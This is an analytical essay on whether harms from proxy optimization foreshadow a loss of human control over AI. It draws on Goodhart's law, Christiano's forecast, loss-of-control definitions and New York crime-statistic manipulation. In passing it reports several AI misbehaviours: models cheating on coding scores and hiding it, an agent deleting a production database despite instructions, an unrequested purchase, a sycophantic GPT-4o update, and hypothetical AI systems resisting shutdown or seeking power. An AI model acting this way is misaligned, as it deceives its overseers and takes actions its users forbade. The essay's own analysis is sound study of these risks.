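# Distinguishing harms from proxy optimization and genuine loss of human control

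## Proxies and the two readings of the harm they do

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about, such as test scores for education or clicks for a website's usefulness. Proxy optimization means choosing actions because they raise the proxy, whether a program or an institution makes the choice. It often does harm, and did so long before machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error on data. People now disagree about what the harm means. Some writers on AI think it is the start of a process in which humanity loses control over its own affairs, meaning roughly that people permanently lose the ability to notice a bad outcome and change it. Others think it is ordinary damage that courts, regulators, firms and voters later correct.

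People can rarely avoid using proxies. The philosopher Sven Neth lists some familiar ones in *Against Proxy Optimization*: step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) explains why they are so common. Anyone choosing among many options has to rank them on a single scale, and somebody has to compile that scale with limited time and money. For example, a journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate (whether others who repeat it will get the same result), but that information doesn't exist yet when the editor has to accept or reject the paper. So the publication records that universities use in hiring don't include it.

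### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually stated more bluntly: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have described something like it in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and asks whether these cases only look alike or share a mechanism.

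*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, the simplest of which requires only an imperfect measure and someone who picks the top of the list. Suppose a firm scores job candidates, and each score is the candidate's true value plus an independent error. Value and error follow the same bell curve around zero. If a candidate scores 4, her expected true value is 2 and the expected error is 2, because the two have identical distributions and the firm can't tell from the score which contributed more.

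For bell curves in general, the expected true value is the score multiplied by

variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error).

With equal variances that fraction is one half. With a better test, whose error has a third of the variance of the true value, it is three quarters, and the candidate who scored 4 has an expected value of 3. The test is unbiased, since its errors average zero across all candidates. The disappointment comes entirely from selecting the top scorers, whose errors tend to be positive. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives an example from basketball. Players in the NBA, the top American league, average about 6'7", yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in it.

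This selection effect is fairly mild. A candidate who scores 8 has an expected value of 4, so picking higher scores still gets the firm better people, though not as good as their scores indicate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can discount the scores. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that it may not be Goodhart's law in the original sense, since the regularity between score and value never collapses. But the mildness depends on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. If enormous errors are common enough, a very high score is mostly a sign of a very large error, and pushing the measure further can become useless or harmful to the goal.

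Harm can also arise without any measurement error, because resources are finite. Neth works through a toy case based on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. People value the sum of happiness and beauty, and can reach any combination (neither below zero) for which 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty is at most 20. They can measure only happiness, so they maximize that. Suppose they start at 3 each, for a total of 6. The budget has some slack, so happiness can rise to about 3.6 with no loss of beauty, and up to that point maximizing the proxy helps. Every further gain in happiness requires giving up some beauty. The proxy reaches its maximum at a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of zero, which brings the total down from the original 6 to about 4.25.

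If the same people had started at 2 and 2, they would have ended up slightly better off than they began. So a proxy that neglects something is most dangerous when the neglected thing starts out in good shape. Neth's general result covers where relentless optimization ends up but not how long it takes to get there, a limit that matters later.

### Gaming the measure

Gaming begins when people change their behavior in response to a measure, which nobody does in the examples above. A coach who recruits by height will find that, because of selection, tall recruits are less gifted than he hoped. If he announces the rule in advance, aspiring players might lie about their height, as Scott Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In the classic story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a supposed one, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to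 breed cobras.

The two problems need different remedies. A statistical discount permanently corrects the selection effect, but applicants who exaggerate can adapt to it. If the coach subtracts two inches from every reported height, they can add two more.

The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because competition can produce what looks like gaming even when no one is gaming the measure. Braganza describes a simulation by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which universities reward publication counts. Laboratories with sloppier methods publish more and so train more of the next generation. Sloppy methods spread as a result, even though no scientist in the model changes methods in response to an incentive.

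For AI systems, the distinction used to be fairly easy to draw. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimizes hard against a reward model, a program that stands in for human judgement. They did not expect their results to capture active manipulation of the proxy, because the models of the time were too weak for it, and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of it. That has started to happen, and Neth cites work from 2025 in which language models cheat on the scoring of coding problems and hide it.

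### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, turned these ideas into a forecast about society in his post *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I, "You get what you measure", starts from much more familiar material than Part II, which concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred pitches and keep whichever works. That method fails for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand what he is doing. Christiano gives other pairs: reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. In each pair, only progress on the first,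 easier goal can be measured soon after the action.

Institutions already lean towards goals that are easy to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will strengthen this tendency, because it can search through a vast number of strategies but needs a measurable objective to do so. People currently have real influence over where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. He argues that this influence will weaken over time, because human reasoning can't keep up with strategies refined by trial and error.

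People will respond by building proxies for what they care about, and the proxies will eventually stop tracking what they care about. Corporations will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Their investors will grow richer and try to use the money to affect the world, while advisers persuade them that they are succeeding. Police forces will reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators will pass laws that seem to address real problems, and will eventually maintain that appearance by undermining the public's ability to perceive problems.

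Christiano then predicts that people will at first manage to fix such problems. They will notice when a proxy has gone wrong, replace it with a better one and add ad hoc restrictions. In the comments under the post, Donald Hobson gives an example. An AI system tasked with reducing crime rates makes the crime report form longer. Reported crime drops, people quickly see why, and they patch the system. Hobson is fairly relaxed about this and expects such systems to be no worse aligned with human interests than modern capitalism, but he grants that after many rounds of patching, the system could come up with a method that people wouldn't notice.

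Then the system becomes too complex for people to reason directly about what has gone wrong and how to fix it. They use trial and error for this too, which requires an easily measured objective, so the repair work now has a proxy of its own. Eventually large attempts at reform run into the combined resistance of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Christiano doubts that everyone will ever agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while, and thoughtful observers will disagree about whether the situation is much worse than the corporate lobbying they are used to.

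The order of these stages limits what present cases can prove. Christiano and his critics both expect regulators to catch and fix bad metrics in the early years. A metric that does damage for a few years before it is fixed is also consistent with both views. They disagree about whether repair gets harder as systems grow more capable, and whether it eventually stops working.

### How readers answered him

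Most of the later dispute already appears in the replies to the post. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and rationality, asks whether this is a future catastrophe or "a description of current events". He says the problem was bad before machine learning, and that existing systems have made it so much worse that he doesn't see much ability left in civilization to get anything a short feedback loop can't measure. He offers this as an observation, without data. Tobias Baumann also sees the resemblance to the present but is less alarmed. He says people already often optimize for what is easy to measure, especially in organisations. People and companies also regularly seek influence, the subject of Part II, and he says this can usually be kept in check at least to a degree. He regards both as perennial issues and finds it hard to predict whether advanced AI will make them better or worse. Christiano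 answers that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, which favours measurable goals. He concedes that this describes the most likely technology and need not hold for every possible AI.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* adds a historical example to the sceptical side. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The critique doesn't claim that its objections are decisive. Dantzig had three advantages that a city police department reorganized around complaint statistics lacks: the error was obviously absurd,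 he was the one who would have had to drink the vinegar, and he lost nothing by dropping the program.

Carl Shulman objects instead that the middle of Christiano's story is unstable. He thinks that if people have AI that is fairly well aligned, meaning that it mostly tries to do what they want, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and will "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they have lost the power to reverse such things, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He doesn't expect a long period in which people live under bad metrics and remain partly in control. Another commenter, SoerenMind, agrees about the extremes but questions how easily people would reach the good one, because somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. Using AI to improve alignment works best if people can check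 its answers, but in that case supervising the systems would have been fairly easy anyway.

Christiano concedes that the phase described in Part I could be quite short in calendar time, and that his median expectation is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a later remark, which a commenter quotes under the post, he says that AI systems seeking power against human wishes are the main way the Part I problem gets locked in. This narrows his claim considerably, since it suggests that bad proxies may start the decline but something more has to make it permanent. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) pursues this question with a list of possible lock-in mechanisms.

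### The two readings

So the same facts support two readings. In the first, present harms from proxy optimization are precursors: they share the causal mechanism of a later loss of control, so their course is evidence about how that loss would happen. Proponents of gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence over economy, culture and state step by step without any AI seizing power, tend to read them this way. In the second, present harms are only loosely analogous to a loss of control. They resemble the early part of Christiano's story but lack whatever would make the damage permanent, so treating them as warnings confuses the effects of a bad metric with the loss of a civilization. Someone who holds this view can think the harms are serious and still deny that they are evidence of a later loss of control.

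Which reading fits a given case depends on five features, all found in Christiano's own account. The first is whether the people affected can tell that the proxy has gone wrong, or whether the optimization has damaged their means of finding out, as it does for his legislators. The second is whether people can still return to an earlier state, or reach one as good, and how quickly and with what sacrifices. The third is what people would lose by switching the system off, including the services and skills that have come to depend on it. The fourth is competitive lock-in, where each party would lose by stopping alone, so all carry on although all would prefer that everyone stop. Christiano's example is a state that slows down and falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

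The last feature is resistance by the system itself. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines a society that has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He says that people would by then have no other options, and that the collective system they had built "could clearly stop you" from rolling the change back. People with no alternative would lose a great deal by switching the system off, but they could still choose to do so unless the system was able to prevent it.

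## What it means to lose control

A society that has handed its work to 100 billion AI employees and can't take it back has lost control by almost any definition. Whether milder cases count depends on the definition, and older industries offer little guidance. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry that a licensed radioactive source has gone missing. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collects these uses. In the car industry the phrase covers a skid, which a driver may correct within seconds, whereas people who write about AI usually mean something much harder to recover from.

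### The definitions in use

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a consensus review by experts from many countries, described loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the first half of this definition but requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new definition therefore includes cases where there is a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control, such as when a country could switch off its AI systems only by going without electricity for a year.

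The 2026 edition covers only what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. A footnote sets aside the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control erodes. Proponents of gradual disempowerment worry mostly about this passive kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, and its definition includes "passively ceding control".

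Neither definition applies to an AI system that simply misbehaves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses a looser definition, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally, this already covers some real incidents. One AI coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Nobody could "reliably direct" either system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, with a significant impact on the European market. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, because its qualifying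 scenarios include an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which covers many ordinary bugs.

The *Playbook* grades cases on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. A harm that people can easily stop but never repair therefore has low persistence. They call mild, easily contained events "Deviation" and don't count them as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it, though this may require great sacrifices. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They put the boundary between Deviation and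 Bounded at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapting a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national significance.

They arrived at these grades by going through 130 works. Forty scenarios in them met at least one of four official definitions, and only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. Eight of the 12 were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that the literature reserves the term for large events, and that nothing had yet happened that deserved it. (They were writing in 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.)

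Stix and colleagues graded both severity and persistence by the same estimate of economic cost, so all 12 scenarios necessarily lie on one diagonal line. They admit that cost is an imperfect proxy. It can't distinguish an enormous harm that people could stop tomorrow from a smaller one that nobody could ever stop, and anyone asking whether a bad metric leads towards a loss of control needs that distinction. They also exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, yet they grant that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which it happened.

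In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, Gideon Futerman (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as a condition in which humanity "loses the ability to meaningfully exert any influence" over civilisation and its direction. This can happen without any AI system escaping. Futerman assumes for the sake of argument that engineers have solved the shutdown problem, so that they can build even powerful systems that stop when asked and don't try to prevent it. He then looks for ways disempowerment could still become permanent, including the cost of switching systems off and competition between those who run them. His threshold is high, because people who kept even a small but meaningful say would not count as disempowered.

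*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that most of the literature on losing control of AI never explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and "reliably achieve those goals", where the goals would not come about by themselves. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and the winner of an honest lottery did not control the draw. Command over things isn't enough to achieve a goal, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On this view, control over AI systems is different from control over what people care about. Writers often imply that losing the first leads to losing the second, but Chin and colleagues object that they don't always make clear how.

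Their definition is broad, and they accept that it means losses of control "have existed for a long time". They list proxies that no longer match the original goal among the ways to lose control, so every harmful proxy is a loss of control to some degree. Under the 2026 edition of the safety report, a harmful proxy is a loss of control only if an AI system also undermines oversight. Adopting either definition would settle the dispute about precursors and loose analogies without examining any cases.

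### The parts of control

A definition that leaves the dispute open must be narrower than the one about goals and must not require a machine to rebel. Under such a definition, control is a specified group's ongoing ability to notice an outcome, decide against it and change it in time, without sacrificing more than it can bear. Loss of control is the lasting loss of that ability. A group that has the ability but fails or refuses to use it has not lost control.

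The definition requires a named group because authors choose different ones without saying so. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, refers to the point where "a human operator" can no longer prevent undesired outcomes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes the perspective of AI developers and their executives, and its list of unacceptable losses includes revenue and reputation alongside human control over the company's own infrastructure. For Futerman, the group is humanity. If a hospital loses control of its scheduling software but the vendor keeps it, a report that "control was lost" is true for the hospital and false for the vendor.

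What the group controls also varies. Chin and colleagues distinguish levels of control, and note that a loss at a lower level need not carry over to a higher one. A city council that can't get honest crime figures from its police force may still be able to dismiss the police chief. In a comment on Futerman's post, Vladimir Nesov asks which civilisation Futerman means. Personal autonomy means running one's own affairs, not the world's, and state sovereignty is similar. So humans might govern a well-resourced civilisation of their own inside a larger one full of AI systems that they don't steer. Whether they would be disempowered depends on which civilisation is meant.

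The steps of noticing, deciding and acting come from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. They form a loop because conditions change and the group has to keep checking. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identifies four places where such a loop can break, and Christiano's police force can illustrate them. Suppose a chief wants less misconduct and tracks the number of complaints.

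- He sees accurate figures, and makes a bad decision anyway.
- His officers suppress complaints, so he decides on the basis of false figures.
- He orders the officers to record every complaint, and they ignore him.
- They obey, but residents have given up on the police and no longer complain, so the figures don't respond.

In each case the misconduct continues. Replacing the chief might fix a bad decision and would do little about residents who have stopped complaining.

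Deciding includes choosing the goal. A thermostat can hold an office within two degrees of 20, but it cannot choose a different target. Chin and colleagues therefore treat the ability to set goals, and to set new ones later, as a separate requirement. Like the thermostat, a school system that could raise any test score but could never agree to measure something else would not meet this requirement.

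The loop also needs enough capacity. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. A regulator can hold its course only if it has responses to match the disturbances it meets. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence and journals flooded with fake submissions. A judge who can expose any single forgery might still lose control if forgeries arrive faster than the court can examine them. Chin and colleagues conclude more generally that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

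"At a bearable cost" is the vaguest part of the definition, and "extremely costly" in the 2026 safety report is no clearer. The threshold of $1.4 billion doesn't help, because it measures the damage an event does, not what people would have to sacrifice to end it. What counts as bearable also depends on the group, since a large firm can absorb a week without its software but a small clinic perhaps can't. Still, any definition without this clause would be worse, because people would count as controlling a system that they could stop only by starving.

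### Whether there was control to lose

David Manheim, who wrote the paper on variants of Goodhart's law with Garrabrant, objected to the whole idea of disempowerment in a comment on Futerman's post. He says that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, and that its proponents have left that control implicit and poorly defined. He tries to make it concrete with three tests.

In the most extreme version of human control, whatever humanity unanimously chooses will happen. Manheim calls that a bit overstated. A weaker version would give the same power to a majority, and he thinks it is already false. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to turn off a data centre and stop running an AI model, they can't reliably make that happen, because existing protections and processes prevent it. He thinks even a supermajority probably couldn't do it reliably, and certainly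 couldn't do it quickly. Critics of gradual disempowerment could therefore reasonably answer that none of this is new, since companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power. AI has so far had little to do with either, and Manheim finds it far from obvious that AI speeds up the process except by helping to concentrate wealth and power.

David Krueger, one of Futerman's mentors on the project, disputes only the claim that AI has had little to do with it. He thinks that claim has been wrong for the last couple of years, and argues that it is also wrong historically if "AI" includes technologies for processing information and modelling people "that help turn money into influence". Krueger sees gradual disempowerment as more or less a continuation of historical trends. He contrasts himself with David Duvenaud, another of Futerman's mentors, who would stress that things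 change once humans become redundant.

Manheim replies that they probably don't disagree much. He says that unless one widens the category to "technologies", the trend is at most a couple of decades old and has held only in narrow circumstances in the recent West. Krueger roughly agrees, offers algorithmic trading and marketing as older examples, and calls the matter subjective and uncertain.

No one in the exchange defends the idea that a majority now has a quick and reliable off switch, so a theory of disempowerment can't use one as its starting point. Although the exchange ends amicably, Krueger never supplies the missing definition, and Manheim's original complaint stands.

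However, his data centre example supports the claim that citizens have little control to lose less than it seems to. Most members of the majority have reason to want the protections that frustrate them, since the same protections prevent 51 per cent of voters from closing a newspaper they dislike. And citizens who can't shut one data centre this week may still be able to elect a legislature that changes the rules for all data centres over several years. This higher-level control is slower and less certain, but people would have to lose it for the thesis to be true. Manheim's remark that companies ignore laws also bears on this higher level, but an ignored law shows weak enforcement, not a lasting inability to enforce.

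It is still unclear whether AI continues an old trend or breaks with it. If Krueger is right, present harms could be an early part of the process the thesis describes. They would be less informative if Duvenaud's emphasis is right, because they have all occurred while societies still needed people to work, fight and pay taxes.

### Four trains that don't stop

A train carrying a thousand passengers is heading towards a broken bridge. It has an emergency brake but does not stop. Four different faults could explain this, and only one is a loss of control in the strict sense.

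Passengers heading toward a broken bridge may have a working brake that anyone can reach and still not use it. Some don't believe the bridge is broken, others enjoy the speed, and the rest are waiting for somebody else to pull the brake. They have control but are using it poorly. Universities that hire by publication counts are often in this position, since a hiring committee could start reading candidates' papers whenever it chose.

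It is harder to say whether people have lost control when using it would require many of them to act together and they can't organise themselves to do so. Futerman considers a world of automated organisations over which humans keep a veto. He says such a world could last indefinitely without counting as permanent disempowerment, because people might still coordinate to shut the systems down. He adds that if they don't manage this before some permanent state arrives, they can't get out. A critic could fairly say that an ability isn't worth much if people can't organise themselves to use it. But a good argument, a frightening near miss or a change of leader could still prompt them to use it, which would be impossible if the systems could no longer be shut down.

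Control may instead be displaced, meaning that someone else has it. A train's brake may work, for example, but the passengers can't stop the train if the brake is in a locked cab and the driver doesn't want to use it.

Suppose the train travels at 30 metres per second and its slow brake reduces that by half a metre per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 900 metres. If the passengers pull the handle 1,000 metres from the gap, the train stops with 100 metres to spare. The next year the company runs the same train at 60 metres per second. It now needs 3,600 metres to stop, and if the passengers pull the handle at the same spot, they reach the gap at about 51 metres per second.

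When a train's speed doubles, its passengers can lose control over whether it stops in time, even though nobody has tampered with the brake. A court or regulator could lose control of a fast-moving industry in the same way. The outcome is terrible for the train's passengers, but the railway can still stop other trains, and it can slow the next one down or fit better brakes. Being too slow to stop becomes a loss of control when there is no next train, or when speeds will always rise faster than the brakes improve.

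Finally, the line connecting the brakes to the wheels may have snapped, so neither the passenger's handle nor the driver's works. If mechanics can reconnect it at the next station, this was a breakdown. If nobody can ever reconnect it or stop the train some other way, the people aboard and the company that owns the train have all lost control.

Under Manheim's extreme test, a unanimous wish to stop would stop a train with an unused or displaced brake, provided that the driver shared it. With a slow brake, unanimity would at least save the next train. With a disconnected brake, it would make no difference. Strictness in this sense depends on whether correction is still possible, regardless of the death toll. A train with a disconnected brake on an endless safe track would be out of control even though it harmed no one. This sense of strictness therefore differs from the *Playbook*'s "Strict"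 grade.

People can lose control of an AI system by giving it up on purpose, as well as through sabotage by the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous AI systems as a route to loss of control. Futerman imagines owners who give up their off switch because they think it wrong to shut down a being with moral standing, or because they consider the AI worthier than any human to guide society. A board member might give up the switch for fear that the other members would use it at the wrong moment.

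### When a company holds the brake

Sometimes a company runs a system that optimizes a proxy and could quickly change it, but the public that bears the harm can't. Whether this counts as loss of control is contested because so many present harms fit the description. The engineering list of four broken loops omits this case because it takes the controller as given and covers only whether the controller succeeds.

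The public suffers the same harm whether the people running an AI system refuse to stop it or are unable to. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can control a situation over which another has lost control. On that view, not counting the public's loss of control because a company is still in charge amounts to taking the company's side. The group in charge may also be very small. The *International AI Safety Report* expected a few companies to dominate decisions about developing and deploying general-purpose AI, and warned that a single model could influence decisions across many organisations.

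Futerman goes further and treats concentrated power as a path to permanent disempowerment. He describes a board that could still shut down its AI chief executive while everyone outside the boardroom has no influence. He also describes a government that could stay in power indefinitely because it no longer has to worry about strikes, protests or soldiers who refuse orders. His definition doesn't quite fit these examples, because the board members and the rulers are part of humanity and have plenty of influence over civilisation. The examples fit only if "humanity" means people in general.

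On the other side, both editions of the safety report require that a system be outside *anyone's* control, and a system that a company can switch off is not. The remedies also differ. A driver has wants and fears, an employer, and a licence he could lose. Passengers can plead with him or sue the railway, and voters can pass a law that puts a second handle in the carriage, but none of this works on a snapped line. Treating the two alike would lead people to seek an engineering fix where they need a lawsuit, or the reverse.

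The public may never have had the control it is supposed to have lost. Lee (2021), whom Chin and colleagues cite, argues that humans never had control and so can't lose it. That seems too sweeping in general, but the public never controlled most private data centres or ranking formulas. Giving more people the power to intervene wouldn't always be better, either. A train that any of a thousand passengers could stop at will might never arrive. And if being excluded from a decision were enough to count as loss of control, most people in history would have experienced it, and the term would add little to older complaints about power. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms of this kind could persuade people that loss of control is a remote and speculative threat.

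The objections are stronger when the system belongs to a company that courts, legislators, customers or its own staff can still push into acting. The problem in that case is that the company has control over the system and the public lacks it, which one can say without claiming that humanity has lost anything. The objections are much weaker in the case Futerman describes, where the public has permanently lost the ability to influence a dictator through strikes, elections or the loyalty of soldiers. The dictator can still stop the system, but the people he excludes have lost control in the strict sense, because they could not change what he does even if they all agreed.

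## Whether people can notice that a metric has gone wrong

People have to notice that a metric is bad before they can correct it, and they often can't tell from the metric itself. Suppose a city's police record 1,000 robberies one year and 900 the next. There may have been a hundred fewer robberies, or there may have been just as many, with officers recording a hundred of them as lost property. The mayor sees the same chart either way. If he rewards the police for a falling number, they can earn the reward by preventing robberies or by misclassifying them, and misclassifying them is probably easier.

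### Genuine ambiguity

Clarke lists "genuine ambiguity" as one of the mechanisms of lock-in. He expects that AI systems pursuing simple proxies will for a while leave people better off than they are today, so reasonable people will disagree about whether anything is wrong. Those who think things are fine can point to the measures that the systems are raising, while their opponents may have only a vague sense that the world could be better. People will struggle to act together against a problem while they disagree about whether it exists.

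Clarke's example is the longstanding debate over whether capitalism is good or bad in the long run. People can disagree about the eventual harms of growth even when the growth figures are accurate. He later considers deception, expecting reported security, health statistics, life satisfaction and GDP to look great because AI systems will be optimizing them, and the gap between appearance and reality to widen as the systems get better at persuasion. Misinformation could make problems harder to identify even if it convinced nobody, by distracting the people trying to work out what is wrong.

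A sceptic can reply that societies have many ways of learning about themselves, most of which don't depend on the metric. A police force that manipulates its crime figures, for example, can't control most of the other sources of information. Robbery victims know what happened to them, hospitals count the injured for their own reasons, journalists look for embarrassing stories, and a court can order an organisation to hand over its records.

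The reply works only while nobody turns the other measures into targets too. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, writes in a summary posted under Clarke's essay that any clear, easily defined metric can become an objective for some AI system, so all such metrics will probably go up. If the mayor began to reward hospitals for treating fewer assault victims, the hospital count would no longer be much of a check on the police.

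### Crime figures in New York

The New York City Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994, a management system in which commanders answer for their crime figures at regular meetings. Most attention goes to "index crimes", the serious offences that make up the headline rate. The department advertises that these have fallen by nearly 80 per cent since 1990. Clarke uses CompStat as a precedent for Christiano's story, but his only source is a podcast.

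*Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) provides better evidence from a survey of 1,770 retired officers. Of those who retired before CompStat, 30.3 per cent said they personally knew of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better. The share was 34.5 per cent for those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and 55.5 per cent between 2002 and 2012. One officer described a clear robbery recorded as a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours. Another said that larcenies were sometimes recorded as "lost property".

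The trend in this survey is more trustworthy than the levels. About half of the retirees who received the questionnaire answered it, some were recalling events from decades earlier, and Eterno and colleagues concede that "personal knowledge" could come from a third person. The share of officers who know of a false report also doesn't measure the share of reports that are false. Still, the jump after 2001 is large, and the officers' other answers suggest a reason for it. They rated the pressure to reduce index crime at 4.5 out of 10 before CompStat, 5.5 in its early years and 6.4 later. The pressure to report accurately also rose at first, from about 5.3 to 5.8, but then fell back to 5.3. So the department used the metric for about seven years with little sign of extra cheating, while managers were also insisting more on accuracy.

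Officers who falsified reports obviously knew about it at the time. It took much longer for anyone with authority over the department to admit it. Eterno and colleagues trace several attempts:

- In March 2004 two police unions said publicly that officers were downgrading crimes.
- The chair of a city commission on police corruption, Mark Pomerantz, asked to see the department's crime reports. The department refused, the mayor wouldn't overrule it, and Pomerantz resigned.
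- Emergency rooms recorded 25,181 visits for assault in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, a period in which the police reported a substantial decline.
- An officer, Adrian Schoolcraft, produced tapes of supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't return to the station house. The department's investigators confirmed his allegations but kept their findings secret until a reporter exposed them in 2012.

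In January 2011 Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the system. A city councillor claimed that his own threat of public hearings had prompted the review, according to NYPD Confidential, a column about the department. NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel* reported that the police still maintained that downgrading happened rarely, if ever. The department's own audits found an error rate of 1.5 per cent for 2011, according to Schuh (2012), *NYPD Officers Say They're Pressured to Keep Crime Stats Low*, which cites the New York Times. But auditing written reports can't reveal a robbery that an officer declined to write up.

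The panel expected to need six months and published its report in July 2013. It concluded that misclassification might have "an appreciable effect on certain reported crime rates" (Morganteen, 2013). It also praised the department's audit programme as "robust", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013). Eterno and colleagues object that the panel reviewed only the auditing, not the written complaints.

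Official confirmation therefore came nineteen years after CompStat began and nine years after the unions spoke up. Plenty of people noticed the problem early, but those with the power to correct it could put off acknowledging it for years. The sceptic is right that channels independent of the proxy existed. Hospital staff had no stake in the police figures, although their counts can also rise for other reasons, such as a change in how they record injuries. The tapes were also independent of the figures, but they required an officer willing to make them, and Eterno and colleagues say that Schoolcraft and other whistleblowers were punished for it. The panel was the least independent channel, since its members were appointed by the commissioner whose figures they were checking.

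It is also unclear how much harm the bad figures did. Clarke finds it plausible that pressure on police to meet their numbers made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. Yet Eterno and Silverman, who argue against CompStat in *The Crime Numbers Game*, agree that serious crime in New York fell very substantially, as Allinson (2012) points out in a review of the book. The police were exaggerating a real improvement, and Clarke expects people to disagree in good faith in situations like this.

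The New York Police Department now publishes corrections to its own figures. *Crime is mostly down in NYC, but the NYPD's audited stats often change the picture* (Lane, 2026) describes an analysis of 95 monthly crime reports from 2018 to 2025, all of which the department later revised upward, by 2.7 per cent on average. In the second quarter of 2025 it announced a fall of 3.4 per cent, which shrank to 0.5 per cent after the audit. Some revisions have innocent causes (a person shot in one month may die in the next, which turns an assault into a homicide), but for subway crime the average revision grew from about 2.2 per cent in 2018–2022 to 11.2 per cent in 2025. Anyone can look up the audited figures, but the mayor and the commissioner hold their press conferences before the audit, and the department still has no outside auditor. In Washington, D.C., NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown'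 in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reports that the city's inspector general found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in oversight of police crime reporting over the past decade.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI found and fixed a bad proxy much faster. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and it completed the release on Friday. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. (It withdrew GPT-4o itself only later.)

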